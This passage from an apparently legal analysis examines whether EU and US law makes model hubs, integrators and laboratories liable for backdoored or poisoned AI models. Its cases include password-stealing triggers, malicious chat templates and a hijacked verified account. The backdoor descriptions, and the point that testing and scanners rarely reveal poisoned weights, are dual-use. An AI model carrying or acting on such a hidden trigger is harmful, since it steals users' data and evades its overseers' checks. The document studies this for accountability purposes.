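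Simple checks of the files around the weights include reading the chat template and recording the fingerprint of the version tested. No check of the weights themselves is certain to reveal an inherited backdoor. The company could also have taken the model directly from the laboratory and done the German fine-tuning itself. That would have left one fewer unknown party in the supply chain and a commercial supplier to pursue a claim against, though it would not have removed the backdoor.

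Proof of careful checking would help the company against a regulator or in a negligence claim. Under the PLD, the company would still have to pay the 400 customers unless it could also prove that nobody could have discovered the backdoor. Limiting what the assistant can do would be a more effective precaution. If the assistant had to ask before deleting files, and the passwords were stored where the model could not read them, the trigger phrase could have done very little even if it had reached all 400 inboxes.

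## What EU law requires of model hubs

The hub is often the easiest party to find. In Case C the attacker has disappeared and the laboratory had nothing to do with the poisoned file, but the company that hosted it has a registered address and assets. The Digital Services Act (DSA) shields hosts from most claims over what their users upload, provided they stay neutral and act once they learn that something is illegal. But model hubs do much more than store files, and in the summer of 2026 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the protection for hosts that decide what their visitors see.

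### What a hub does besides storing files

Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and dangerous loading code, and labels files that look unsafe. In February 2024 the security company JFrog noted that users could still download the labelled files. Visitors can sort models by likes or downloads, or look at a list of trending models. A badge marks some organisations as verified. Other tools convert models between file formats, and the company also sells hosting to developers who want to run models on its machines, as Fortune (2026) reports.

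Any of these services could give a victim an argument against the hub. A scan may have revealed the backdoor, and a high ranking may have brought the model to the integrator's attention. A conversion tool produces a file that the uploader did not make. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's conversion service and use its official bot to propose altered files to other people's repositories.

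Hugging Face may soon belong to Nvidia, which trains models itself. Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* on 3 September 2026 that Nvidia had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the platform, which has more than 18 million users. The sale has not closed, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that it still needed regulatory clearance. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

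Nvidia has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face and calls itself the largest contributor there. Huang promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder. If the hub's rankings ever favoured Nvidia's models, Hugging Face would find it harder to argue in court that it is a neutral host.

### Why models are hard to moderate

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) opens with GPT-4chan, a model that almost everyone could see was a problem. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher made it in 2022 by fine-tuning GPT-J, the model that Mithril Security would edit a year later, on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board. He let GPT-4chan post over 30,000 messages there and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Three days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher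 added warnings and disabled the features that let casual visitors run it. The staff eventually blocked it completely. At the time, the company had no content policy that covered such a case.

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are hard to moderate because they are both content and tools. A model can memorise and reproduce unlawful material from its training text, so hosting the model may amount to hosting that material. Unlike a video or post, a model is also a tool, and most of the harm depends on what later users do with it. For example, someone can use an image generator to illustrate a children's book or to produce fake nudes of a classmate.

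Backdoors make harmful models harder to detect by testing. One student tried GPT-4chan four times with harmless tweets and got a racial slur on the first attempt. The poisoned copy in Case C would have given the same student polite replies. A hub also can't simply ban every model with a backdoor, because researchers publish such models so that others can test detectors on them. Whether the same weights are a research sample or a trap may depend on what the page hosting them discloses.

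Gorwa and Veale concluded in November 2023 that hubs operated in "a sort of regulatory vacuum" between platform law and AI law. That is less true now, because the Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024 and Hugging Face has a content policy that bans material designed to damage or break into computer systems. In July 2026 the European Commission was examining a report that Hugging Face gave access to tools for making child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people without their consent. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Commission pointed to the DSA and the AI Act. The DSA's rules on illegal content would also apply to backdoors, although the Commission was not examining those.

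### How the Digital Services Act protects a host

Under Article 6 of the DSA, a service that stores information at a user's request is not liable for that information if it does not know that it is illegal. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge or awareness, it keeps its protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it. The DSA does not specify how many hours or days this allows.

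Under Article 7, a host does not lose its protection from liability merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily, diligently and in good faith. Hugging Face can therefore scan every upload without becoming responsible for everything its scanner misses. Article 8 bars member states and regulators from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store or to look for illegal activity. For example, a German court could not order the hub to inspect all its three million models for backdoors.

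Article 16 requires every host to offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. A proper notice gives the exact location of the material, explains why it is illegal, and normally includes the sender's name and email address and a statement of good faith. The host is treated as knowing about that specific item if the notice would let a diligent host recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A user's report that a model "behaves strangely" is not enough, but a researcher easily meets this standard by sending the repository's address and quoting the line of the chat template that downloads a malicious script.

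Suppose instead that a researcher reports a backdoor in a model's weights and supplies the trigger phrase. The hub could run the model with that phrase and check the output. Article 16 excuses the hub from detailed legal work but does not mention technical work. A company whose business is running models could reasonably be expected to spend an hour on such a test. If the researcher has only a scanner's statistical score, the hub can do little to confirm the report.

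Article 6 can exempt a hub from liability, but it does not create liability. When the exemption does not apply, a customer must still establish that the hub is liable under some other rule, usually national negligence law. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, a law firm's commentary on the recent rulings, likewise says that hosts that lose the exemption can still contest fault and causation.

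Article 54 of the DSA offers a more direct route, because it lets users of a service seek compensation for damage caused by a host's breach of its own DSA duties, such as ignoring a notice. The integrator qualifies because it uses the hub. The customer probably doesn't, unless her assistant fetches the model from the hub on her behalf, and even then it is open to dispute whether she counts as a user.

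### When a poisoned model is illegal content

The DSA defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. No EU law expressly bans backdoors in AI models. The closest rule is probably Article 7 of the 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, which makes it a crime to distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as hacking, if the distributor intends someone to use it to commit such an offence.

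The Mir2k files fit that description because they contained a trojan. Poisoned weights are slightly harder to classify, since a model that usually writes good German letters and only rarely steals a password is not obviously designed primarily for theft. But in Case C the attacker adapted a working model solely for theft. A court would probably look at that alteration and ignore the many harmless things the model can still do.

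The engineer in Case B commits no crime by publishing her version, because she doesn't intend one. Her file could still be illegal content, because the definition covers information that is illegal in relation to an activity, and the contractor is waiting to use the file to steal passwords. That reading seems right once somebody has demonstrated the backdoor. If it were wrong, a hub could learn that a model has a backdoor for stealing passwords and leave it online because the uploader is innocent. A clearly labelled research sample is different, because nobody is using it against anyone.

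The hub can remove a model for breaking its content policy without resolving any of this, since the model need not be illegal. Article 17 still requires the hub to give the uploader reasons. Illegality matters to the customer, however, because a hub does not lose its Article 6 protection by leaving a merely undesirable model online.

### When a scanner's warning counts as knowledge

Under Article 7, a hub does not lose its exemption because it runs a scanner, but the article does not protect a hub that ignores what the scanner finds. Under recital 22, a host can gain knowledge of illegal content through its own investigations, but a general awareness that its service contains some illegal content does not count as such knowledge. The legal effect of an alert therefore depends on how specific and reliable it is.

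If Hugging Face matches a named file to a known trojan and labels it unsafe but leaves it available, it will struggle to argue that it was unaware of facts making the illegality apparent. The label would be the best evidence for a customer suing the hub. It might also help the hub, because an integrator who downloaded the file despite the warning would look much more careless than the hub.

Alerts about weights are much weaker evidence. Suppose that a hub holds a million models, of which 100 have a backdoor in their weights. At the rates Bulut measured when comparing models with their clean originals, a scan would find 85 of the 100 and also flag about 21,900 clean models:

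85 ÷ (85 + 21,900) ≈ 0.4 percent

Only about one flagged model in 260 would have a backdoor. The assumed total of 100 backdoored models is a guess, since nobody knows the real number, but the share stays low unless backdoors are far more common. Such an alert doesn't make illegality apparent, and a hub that deleted every flagged model would remove thousands of people's honest work. An alert might justify a second test, and a confirmed result from that test would be stronger evidence of illegality.

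A hub might also argue, at some risk, that an automatic alert is not knowledge until an employee reads it. In *AGCOM v Google Ireland*, the second of the 2026 rulings, the Court of Justice held that a host can gain knowledge from an examination of content, whether people or machines carry it out. The Court was discussing a different kind of examination, so whether this applies to malware scans remains open, but it's hard to see why a company should escape liability by leaving its alerts unread.

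### The 2026 rulings on active hosts

Both rulings interpret Article 14 of the EU's 2000 E-Commerce Directive, which the DSA has replaced with a nearly identical rule. Matheson considers it possible but uncertain that the Court will interpret the DSA the same way.

The first ruling, *WebGroup Czech Republic and Coyote System*, came from the Court's Grand Chamber on 16 June 2026. Coyote runs a driving-assistance service that passes on users' reports of roadside checks. France can forbid such services to pass on reports of certain checks, and the Court had to decide whether Coyote was merely hosting its users' messages. According to ACA-Europe's (2026) digest of EU case law, a host loses its protection if it has either knowledge of the information or control over it, and an algorithm can exercise that control even if nobody at the company reads the messages.

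The exact wording of the control test matters a great deal for model hubs. Under the *AGCOM* judgment, which kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026) reproduces in English, an operator has control if its algorithm does more than categorise and index information to make it accessible, and determines "in the interest of the operator or its service" whether, how and in what order to show that information. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the June ruling, *Information society services* (2026), omits both qualifications and makes the ruling look broader than it is.

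*AGCOM*, decided on 16 July, concerned a €750,000 fine that Italy's communications regulator imposed on Google over gambling advertisements in YouTube videos. The videos' creator belonged to YouTube's partner programme, which shares advertising revenue. Before admitting a channel, Google examined its main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and their titles and descriptions. The Court held that this review gave Google knowledge of the channel's essential content, so Google was no longer a neutral host of it. The Court distinguished this review from the standard checks YouTube applies to every video. A host also does not stop being neutral by using tools to detect illegal content, coming across an illegal item by chance, or receiving a notice about one.

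Hugging Face's ordinary scans should therefore be compatible with neutrality, because they apply to every upload. Search, tags and sorting by downloads should be too, because they look like categorisation and indexing. Charging for storage is also compatible with neutrality, as the Court held in L'Oréal v eBay (2011).

The trending list is a less certain case. It determines which models people see first, and a commercial hub surely publishes it partly in its own interest, because active visitors may become paying customers. If that were enough to remove a host's protection, almost every popular website would lose it. Recital 22 of the DSA states that recommending items based on users' preferences does not by itself give a host specific knowledge, but the recital does not mention control. Matheson reads the rulings narrowly and thinks that basic recommendations remain compatible with neutrality.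 That is probably right for a list that ranks models only by recent likes and downloads. A list that ranked partners' models higher because they paid, or because the models ran on the hub's own servers, would be much closer to what the Court described.

A verified badge should not affect the hub's liability much, because confirming that an account belongs to OpenAI identifies the uploader without revealing anything about the weights. A commercial partnership is riskier. If the hub tested a laboratory's new model, wrote the launch announcement and shared the revenue, a court could compare this to Google's review of its partners' channels.

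It is also unclear how much protection an active host loses. In the eBay case, a platform that had helped promote particular offers lost its exemption for those offers only. The June ruling is worded more broadly. It treats a service with a controlling algorithm as something other than hosting, and removes the ban on general monitoring duties for such a service. On the narrow reading, a hub that put a poisoned model at the top of its front page might be liable for that model and still be a neutral host of the other three million. On the broad reading, member states could require the hub to inspect everything it stores. The narrow reading makes more sense for a website where most visitors already know which model they want.

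Lawyers disagree about whether the Court is moving in a good direction. In Pinsent Masons' *Online platforms responsible for content selected by algorithms*, David Barker warns against making intermediaries liable for everything in all circumstances, while Wesley Horion notes that the same unlawful content may now have different consequences depending on whether a platform only hosts it or also promotes it. For backdoors in weights, losing the exemption may matter less than either expects, because a negligence claim would still fail if no reasonable check would have revealed the backdoor. YouTube's reviewers could see that a channel was about gambling, but a reviewer who tried the poisoned model in Case C would see a good German letter.

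### When a hub is liable as a supplier

The PLD puts a hub at greater risk in one respect, because a supplier can be liable under it without knowing about the defect. Under recital 38, a platform that acts as a manufacturer, importer or distributor is as liable as any other business in that role, while one that is only an intermediary between traders and consumers keeps its protection under the DSA.

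Hugging Face is the manufacturer of models it trains itself, such as its SmolLM series, if it supplies them commercially. It could also become a manufacturer by running other people's models. If it offered a chatbot under its own name using the poisoned model, it would be in the same position as the integrator. If it only rented out computers for customers to run any model they liked, it would be more like the seller of an assistant that comes without a model. The DSA would help Hugging Face less when models run on its computers than when users download them, because the harm would come from running the file, not just storing it.

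When a manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8(1)(c) lets victims sue the importer, which is whoever first places the product on the EU market. A Chinese laboratory that uploads a model to its own account and offers it to Europeans places it on the market itself, so the hub isn't the importer. The hub might be the importer if it used its own account to supply a model that the laboratory had never offered in Europe. Article 8(1)(c) also covers fulfilment service providers, which perform at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. That definition was clearly written for parcels, although a hub could be described as warehousing and dispatching files.

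The most serious question is whether a hub is a distributor. Article 4(14) of the EU's Product Liability Directive defines a distributor as anyone in the supply chain, other than the manufacturer or importer, who makes a product available on the market. Under Article 8(3), if no manufacturer, importer or other responsible business in the EU can be identified, a distributor is liable if it fails to name one, or the distributor that supplied it, within a month of the victim's request.

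If the model came from a French laboratory, the hub could avoid liability under this rule by naming the laboratory. If it came from a Chinese laboratory with no importer or representative in the EU, the hub would have nobody suitable to name, and in Case A it could be strictly liable for a backdoor that even the laboratory had missed. Someone who downloaded the model straight from the hub would need this rule. The customer in Case A does not need it if her assistant comes from a German company, because that company is a manufacturer in the EU.

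The better view is that the uploader supplies the model and the hub stores it, although a victim can argue that the hub is a distributor because its servers deliver every copy and it makes money from the traffic. Recital 38 of the PLD would have little purpose if every platform that delivered a digital product were automatically a distributor. The CRA also supports the hub, because under its recital 20, merely hosting software on an open repository does not count as making it available on the market, and the operator is a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially itself. That recital does not govern the PLD, but both laws define "making available" in almost the same words.

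Under Article 8(4), a hub that is not a distributor can still be treated as one. The rule applies to platforms where consumers can conclude distance contracts with traders, and only if the platform presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe it comes from the platform or from a trader under its control. A normal Hugging Face page does not meet the second condition because it shows the uploader's name before the model's. It is also doubtful whether downloading a free model forms a contract with a trader. A page headed "recommended by Hugging Face", with a button to start a paid subscription, would come much closer to meeting both conditions.

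The CRA's category of open-source steward, which carries lighter duties, does not cover a hub's storage of models either. Recital 19 mentions hosting as one form of support, but storing three million models uploaded by others is not sustained support for any particular one. Hugging Face may well be a steward of its Transformers library, or the library's manufacturer if the company monetises it. In either role, it would have duties over a flaw like the one Pluto Security disclosed in June, whatever its position as a host.

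### Cases C and D before and after a notice

In Case C, suppose that the attacker uploads the poisoned copy on 1 March and the integrator downloads it on the 10th. The hub's scanner finds nothing, and nobody reports the copy until the 12th. If the hub removes the file on the 13th, Article 6 protects it from the customer's claim, because it had no duty to search for the backdoor and one day is quick enough. The customer has no claim against the hub under the PLD either, because she can sue the integrator as manufacturer of the assistant and nothing on the attacker's page suggested that the model came from the hub.

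She would have a stronger case if the copy had reached the top of a trending list and a court treated the list as control by the hub. She would then have to prove that the hub was careless, which would be nearly impossible if the weights were poisoned. She would have a fair argument if the template was poisoned, because researchers had shown by February 2026 that attackers could use templates this way and that the hub's scans missed them.

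Now suppose a researcher reports the file on 5 March, quoting the malicious template, and the hub does nothing until the 12th. The hub would probably lose its protection, because a week is a long time to leave a few lines of readable malicious code online. The integrator downloaded the file on the 10th, so prompt removal would have prevented the harm. The customer therefore has a plausible negligence claim, and the integrator can claim under Article 54 for its own losses. If the integrator had downloaded the file on the 4th, both claims would probably fail, because removing the page would not have deleted the integrator's copy and Article 6 does not require a hub to warn people who already have the file.

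A notice gives the hub knowledge of the specific item it identifies, but the timdedid account had published the same model three times. Identical files have identical fingerprints, so the hub could find the other two in seconds. A court could order it to do so, because the June ruling confirms that automatically blocking specific, identified information is not general monitoring. Without an order the position is less clear, although a hub that had confirmed one copy and left two others under the same account would look careless. Under Article 23, the hub must also suspend users who frequently upload manifestly illegal content. A copy on another hub needs its own notice.

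Case D is easier for the hub at first because the thief uses a real login, so the hub is still storing a file at the request of what appears to be a genuine user. The verified badge is accurate in that the account belongs to the laboratory. Article 6 protects the hub until it learns of the swap, unless the thief got in because the hub failed to secure its login system. In that case, the customer's complaint would be about the hub's own security, which Article 6 does not cover because it applies only to liability for stored information.

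Once notified, the hub has less excuse for delay than in Case C. The report will probably come from the laboratory, which can prove its identity and supply the fingerprint of the clean version. The hub can quickly compare that fingerprint with the hosted file's, disable the page and restore the original file. Even a day or two of delay would be hard to justify, since anyone who checked the account's name would have good reason to trust the file.

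If the attacker had broken into the hub and replaced the file there, as an intruder might have done in July 2026, Article 6 would not apply, because no user had asked the hub to store the poisoned version. The customer could sue in negligence even if nobody had notified the hub, and the dispute would be about whether the hub had taken reasonable care of its systems.

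## Whether Section 230 protects model hubs in the United States

Section 230, a 1996 statute, bars courts in the United States from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. Most courts apply it regardless of what the service knew, so a hub that leaves a poisoned file online after learning about it usually keeps its protection, though it can lose its protection under EU law. A customer who sues a hub in an American court must therefore show that the statute doesn't cover model files, or that her complaint is about something other than the decision to host the file.

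### What a hub has to establish

The defence in Section 230(c)(1) has three elements. The hub must provide an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and someone else must have provided that information.

A hub qualifies as an interactive computer service because the term includes any system that gives multiple users access to a server. The definitions, reproduced in Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017), also cover suppliers of tools that screen, organise or translate content, so a hub keeps its status if it runs a scanner or a search engine. Section 230 also protects users of these services. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's supreme court applied this protection to a woman who had reposted another person's article in online newsgroups. Someone who copies a poisoned model unchanged from one hub to another could rely on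 the same rule.

Whether a claim treats the hub as a publisher depends on what the hub would have had to do to avoid liability. If it would have had to screen uploads better or remove a file sooner, Section 230 normally bars the claim. In the leading case, *Zeran v. America Online*, someone had posted fake advertisements for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number on them. Zeran argued that AOL was liable because it had been slow to remove them after he complained. Wilkinson (1997), writing for a federal appeals court, rejected the argument, reasoning that if complaints created liability, services would have a reason to delete whatever anyone complained about.

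The information must also come from someone else, so anyone responsible even in part for creating or developing it has no protection. In the *Roommates.com* case (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a website helps to develop content if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The hub in Case C contributes nothing to the backdoor by storing the attacker's file. The engineer in Case B could try the same argument, since her German letters did not contribute to the backdoor either, but retraining a model changes it far more than reposting changes an article.

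Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law. In Case C, the laboratory could therefore bring a trademark claim against a hub that knowingly kept hosting a fake release under the laboratory's name, but that claim would not compensate the customer.

### Whether executable weights are information

The hub's best precedent is *Green v. America Online* (Rosenn, 2003), decided by the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Another user in an AOL chat room sent John Green a "punter", a small program that froze his computer, and Green said that AOL took no effective action when he reported the sender. He argued that "information" in Section 230 means knowledge passed to a person, not an unseen signal that stops a machine. The court rejected this argument. It noted that the dictionary lists "signal" as a meaning of "information", and held that Green's narrower reading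 would defeat the statute's purpose.

App stores have won on similar facts. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), users downloaded a fake cryptocurrency wallet from Apple's App Store and lost their coins. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their claims that Apple should have vetted the app properly. The decision is unpublished and does not bind later courts. If a malicious program counts as information, model weights should too, because they are a list of numbers that does nothing until another program loads it. A chat template is an even easier case because it is readable text.

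The customer can reply that the statute distinguishes software from content. It defines an "access software provider" as someone who supplies software for handling content, which suggests that Congress regarded the two as different. The words "publisher or speaker" come from defamation law, where the damage depends on somebody reading and believing a statement, but a backdoored model can send out passwords without anyone believing anything. American judges have also separated what code expresses from what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a DVD-unlocking program because the order targeted the program's function. That case concerned free speech, not Section 230, but the distinction applies well to a backdoor.

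The hub would probably win this argument today. *Green* involved a harmful program and an ignored complaint, and the court considered almost exactly the reading that the customer needs. But Green represented himself, and the court disposed of his argument in a paragraph. A well-represented victim in another part of the country could reasonably ask a court to think again. (A court could also hold that weights are a product in tort law and still "information" under Section 230, because the tests are different.)

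### Design claims

Since Section 230 covers only information provided by others, plaintiffs often sue over the platform's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), three young men had died in a car crash after one of them used a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The Ninth Circuit let the parents pursue a claim that Snap's design encouraged dangerous driving, because the claim did not depend on anything a user had posted.

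*Lemmon* is still good law, but the Ninth Circuit has since read it narrowly. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), it held that Section 230 barred design claims about dating app features it considered inseparable from publishing users' content. It also protected Twitter, now X, from some product liability claims over child abuse material. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in May 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026). But the Ninth Circuit let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that Twitter had made such material too hard to report. A hub whose reporting form did not work could face a similar claim.

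Courts elsewhere disagree about how far design claims can go. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling, counts eight courts that protect decisions about how to present users' content and four that do not. Meta has an interest in that count, which oversimplifies the disagreement. The petition puts the Fourth Circuit among the four because of a 2022 case about background-check websites, but in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) the same court barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise a mass murderer.

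Even courts that read Section 230 narrowly offer little help to the victim of a poisoned file. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in April 2026 that the state could sue over Instagram's allegedly addictive design because the alleged harm came from the design, not the content (Law360, *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit*, 2026). Endless scrolling could harm a teenager whatever the posts contained, but a hub's download button causes harm only if the file is malicious. A claim about the button would therefore still depend on the file's content.

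*Lemmon* would apply to software that the hub wrote, such as the loading library in which Pluto Security found a flaw. It could also apply to a hub that ran a poisoned model for visitors and let it execute commands or open their files, because the complaint would concern the hub's own design choice to give an untested model too much access. Verifying an account involves no comparable design flaw, unless the hub gives out badges without checking who receives them.

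### Failure to warn

In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), two men used a networking website for people in the modeling industry to lure women to fake auditions and rape them. The site's owner allegedly knew about the men from an outside source and did not warn its members. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a failure-to-warn claim, because the owner could have issued a warning without removing or changing any user's post.

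The decision still stands, but the trial court later dismissed the case because the owner had no special relationship with the victim requiring it to protect her from other people's crimes. In *Grindr*, the Ninth Circuit refused to extend the ruling to warnings about a general possibility of harm. Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reports that social media companies argue Section 230 bars failure-to-warn claims altogether.

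A hub that hosts free files could still face a failure-to-warn claim if it has confirmed that a particular file is malicious. It can warn users without deleting anything, by putting a notice on the page and emailing everyone who downloaded the file while logged in. The hub would argue that it learned of the problem by inspecting users' files, which is a publisher's job, whereas Internet Brands learned of the rapists from elsewhere. That argument would be weaker if the hub learned of the problem from a security company's report. If the hub runs the model itself, warning users is even easier because it can show the warning before they type anything.

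The customer would also have a better argument for a duty to warn than the victim in *Internet Brands* had. The website in that case only introduced people, but a hub delivers the harmful file from its own servers. Under section 388 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person who supplies an object that they know or should know is dangerous must take reasonable care to warn its users, even if they supply it for free. A court would have to extend that rule from objects to files. It would also have to decide whether the hub owes this duty only to the integrator, whose address it has, or also to the integrator's customers.

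### Recommendations and badges

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) is a greater legal risk for platforms that promote content. A ten-year-old girl died after TikTok showed her a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. The Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. The court acknowledged that this might conflict with *Green*, but noted that AOL had not recommended anything. The decision still binds federal courts in the Third Circuit. Most other appeals courts that have considered the question have held that Section 230 protects recommendations.

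*Anderson* would not apply to a hub that only stores free files. The judges suggested that TikTok might have looked more like a repository if the girl had found the video by searching for it. An integrator who searches for a model by name is in that position, but one who picks a model from the hub's trending list is closer to the girl's actual position. The hub can argue that its list is ranked by likes and downloads and is not tailored to each visitor. That argument seems good for an automatic ranking, but not for a list of staff favourites.

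A badge is easier to classify because it is the hub's own statement. In *Wozniak v. YouTube* (2024), scammers hijacked YouTube channels and used videos of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak to steal bitcoin. A California appeals court held that Section 230 barred most of the claims. But it let the plaintiffs amend their claim that YouTube had displayed verification badges on the hijacked channels, because YouTube would be responsible for information it created itself.

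That is almost exactly Case D, in which the thief replaces the file in the laboratory's verified account. The customer still has to show that the badge was misleading, which it was not if it means only that the account belongs to the laboratory. The customer has a much better claim if the hub states on its help page that models from verified accounts are safe and someone relied on that statement. In *Diep*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that Section 230 did not protect Apple's own claims about its store's safety, but the plaintiffs lost on that point because they had not described the alleged deception in enough detail.

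### Whether a hub is a seller

Plaintiffs have also tried to hold online marketplaces strictly liable as sellers. In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), a woman had bought a dog collar from another company through Amazon. The collar broke, and the retractable lead recoiled into her face and blinded her in one eye. A Third Circuit panel held that Amazon was a seller under Pennsylvania law and that Section 230 barred her failure-to-warn claim but not her claims about Amazon's part in selling the collar. The full court then vacated the decision, so it is no longer precedent, and the parties settled before Pennsylvania's supreme court could answer the state-law question.

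In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded and burned a customer. Another company had sold the battery on Amazon, but Amazon had stored it, taken the payment and shipped it in an Amazon box. The court found that Section 230 did not protect Amazon, since the claim did not depend on the text of the listing. The Texas Supreme Court disagreed about Amazon's status the next year, holding in *Amazon.com v. McMillan* that Amazon is not the seller of goods it never owns.

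A free download shares only the storage and delivery of the item with the features that mattered in *Bolger*, and a badge would not supply the others. A hub that charged for other people's models would be more exposed. Gorwa and Veale describe one such marketplace, Algorithmia, which was founded in 2013 and took a fee each time a customer used a developer's model. Even there, the victim would face a difficulty that Bolger did not, because a model file is both the product and, if *Green* is right, the information, whereas a battery is plainly separate from the listing that advertises it.

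A hub that runs a model and sells its output has the weakest claim to protection. It can argue that the attacker's weights determined the output, so the attacker provided it. But the hub's computers generated the words, and the definition of a content provider includes anyone partly responsible for creating or developing information. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect content generated by AI, but the Supreme Court did not rule on the point. A hub that only rents out computers and lets the customer choose the model and the prompt has a much stronger claim than one that offers a chatbot under its own name.

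### Careless scanning and the terms of service

If Section 230 does not apply, the customer still has to prove that the hub did something wrong, such as scanning carelessly. American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from crime, but someone who undertakes to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly if those people rely on the protection or if the carelessness increases their risk. An integrator that skipped its own checks because the hub's page reported a clean scan could use this rule, but it could not claim reliance if it never looked at the scan result.

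Scanning also creates little risk that a hub will owe damages to a developer whose clean model it flags by mistake. Section 230(c)(2), as published in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, protects services that block objectionable material in good faith and those that supply the technical means to do so. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied this protection to a security company whose program had blocked another company's software.

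A hub's terms of service usually protect the hub more than the victim. In *Green*, AOL's agreement set rules of conduct and let AOL remove messages that broke them, but disclaimed liability for failing to remove them or removing them late. The court held that AOL had not breached the agreement because it had never promised to protect subscribers from one another. If a hub's terms banned malware but contained a similar disclaimer, the ban would likewise not be a promise to protect users from malware.

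Section 230 may not protect a hub that breaks a specific promise to remove a model. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a Yahoo employee had told a woman that she would personally get fake profiles posted by the woman's former boyfriend removed. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not stop the woman from suing over the broken promise. If a hub employee emails a researcher that a poisoned model "will be gone by tonight", the hub might have a similar obligation to the researcher, but it is unlikely to have one to an integrator who never saw the email.

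The hub's terms may not bind everyone who downloads a file. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the court held that users had not agreed to a free program's licence terms when they clicked a download button without scrolling down to the terms below it. Someone whose software fetches a model automatically, without an account, could also argue that they never agreed. The integrator's customer has not agreed to the hub's terms either. In some states, including California, a company generally cannot use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence, and a hub that knew a file was stealing passwords and did nothing might be grossly negligent.

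### Appeals and bills in 2026

A ruling in August 2026 made Section 230 less useful to defendants without changing which claims it bars. In *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A platform that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 must therefore wait until the case ends to appeal. The Tenth Circuit takes the same view, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs.

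In the meantime, the plaintiff can demand internal documents, which for a hub would include its scan logs and any staff discussion of what to do with a flagged file. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that the expense will lead services to take down lawful speech, and that smaller services can least afford it. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, likewise regard early dismissal as the statute's main benefit. Their concern applies to small model hubs, but a hub can still win at the outset if the trial judge agrees that Section 230 applies, so the ruling matters only when the judge disagrees.

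Meta has asked the Supreme Court to review this decision and the rulings from Nevada and Massachusetts. MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reports the Massachusetts petition. If the Court took the Nevada or Massachusetts case, it could settle how far design claims can go, but neither case raises the question of whether software is information.

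Congress could settle that question. A reform text from Senator Warner's office would replace the word "information" in Section 230(c)(1) with "speech", and remove protection where the service has accepted payment to make the speech available. Under that wording, the customer would have a much stronger argument that a password-stealing model is not covered. The hub could also cite the proposal as some support for its position under the present law, since there would be less reason to change the word if "information" already meant only speech.

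Other proposals go further. In December 2025, Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A 2023 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which lapsed with an earlier Congress, would have removed the protection for claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. That might have covered hosting a language model. In November 2026, some senators still hoped to attach online-safety legislation to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Such a law could impose new duties on platforms without amending Section 230.

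### A flagged file that stays online for ten days

Suppose an attacker uploads a copy of a known model with a trojan attached. On 1 June the hub's scanner matches the trojan to known malware, but the hub doesn't label or remove the file until the 11th. A freelance designer finds the model through the hub's search, downloads it on the 6th and runs it. The trojan empties her cryptocurrency wallet, which held $8,000.

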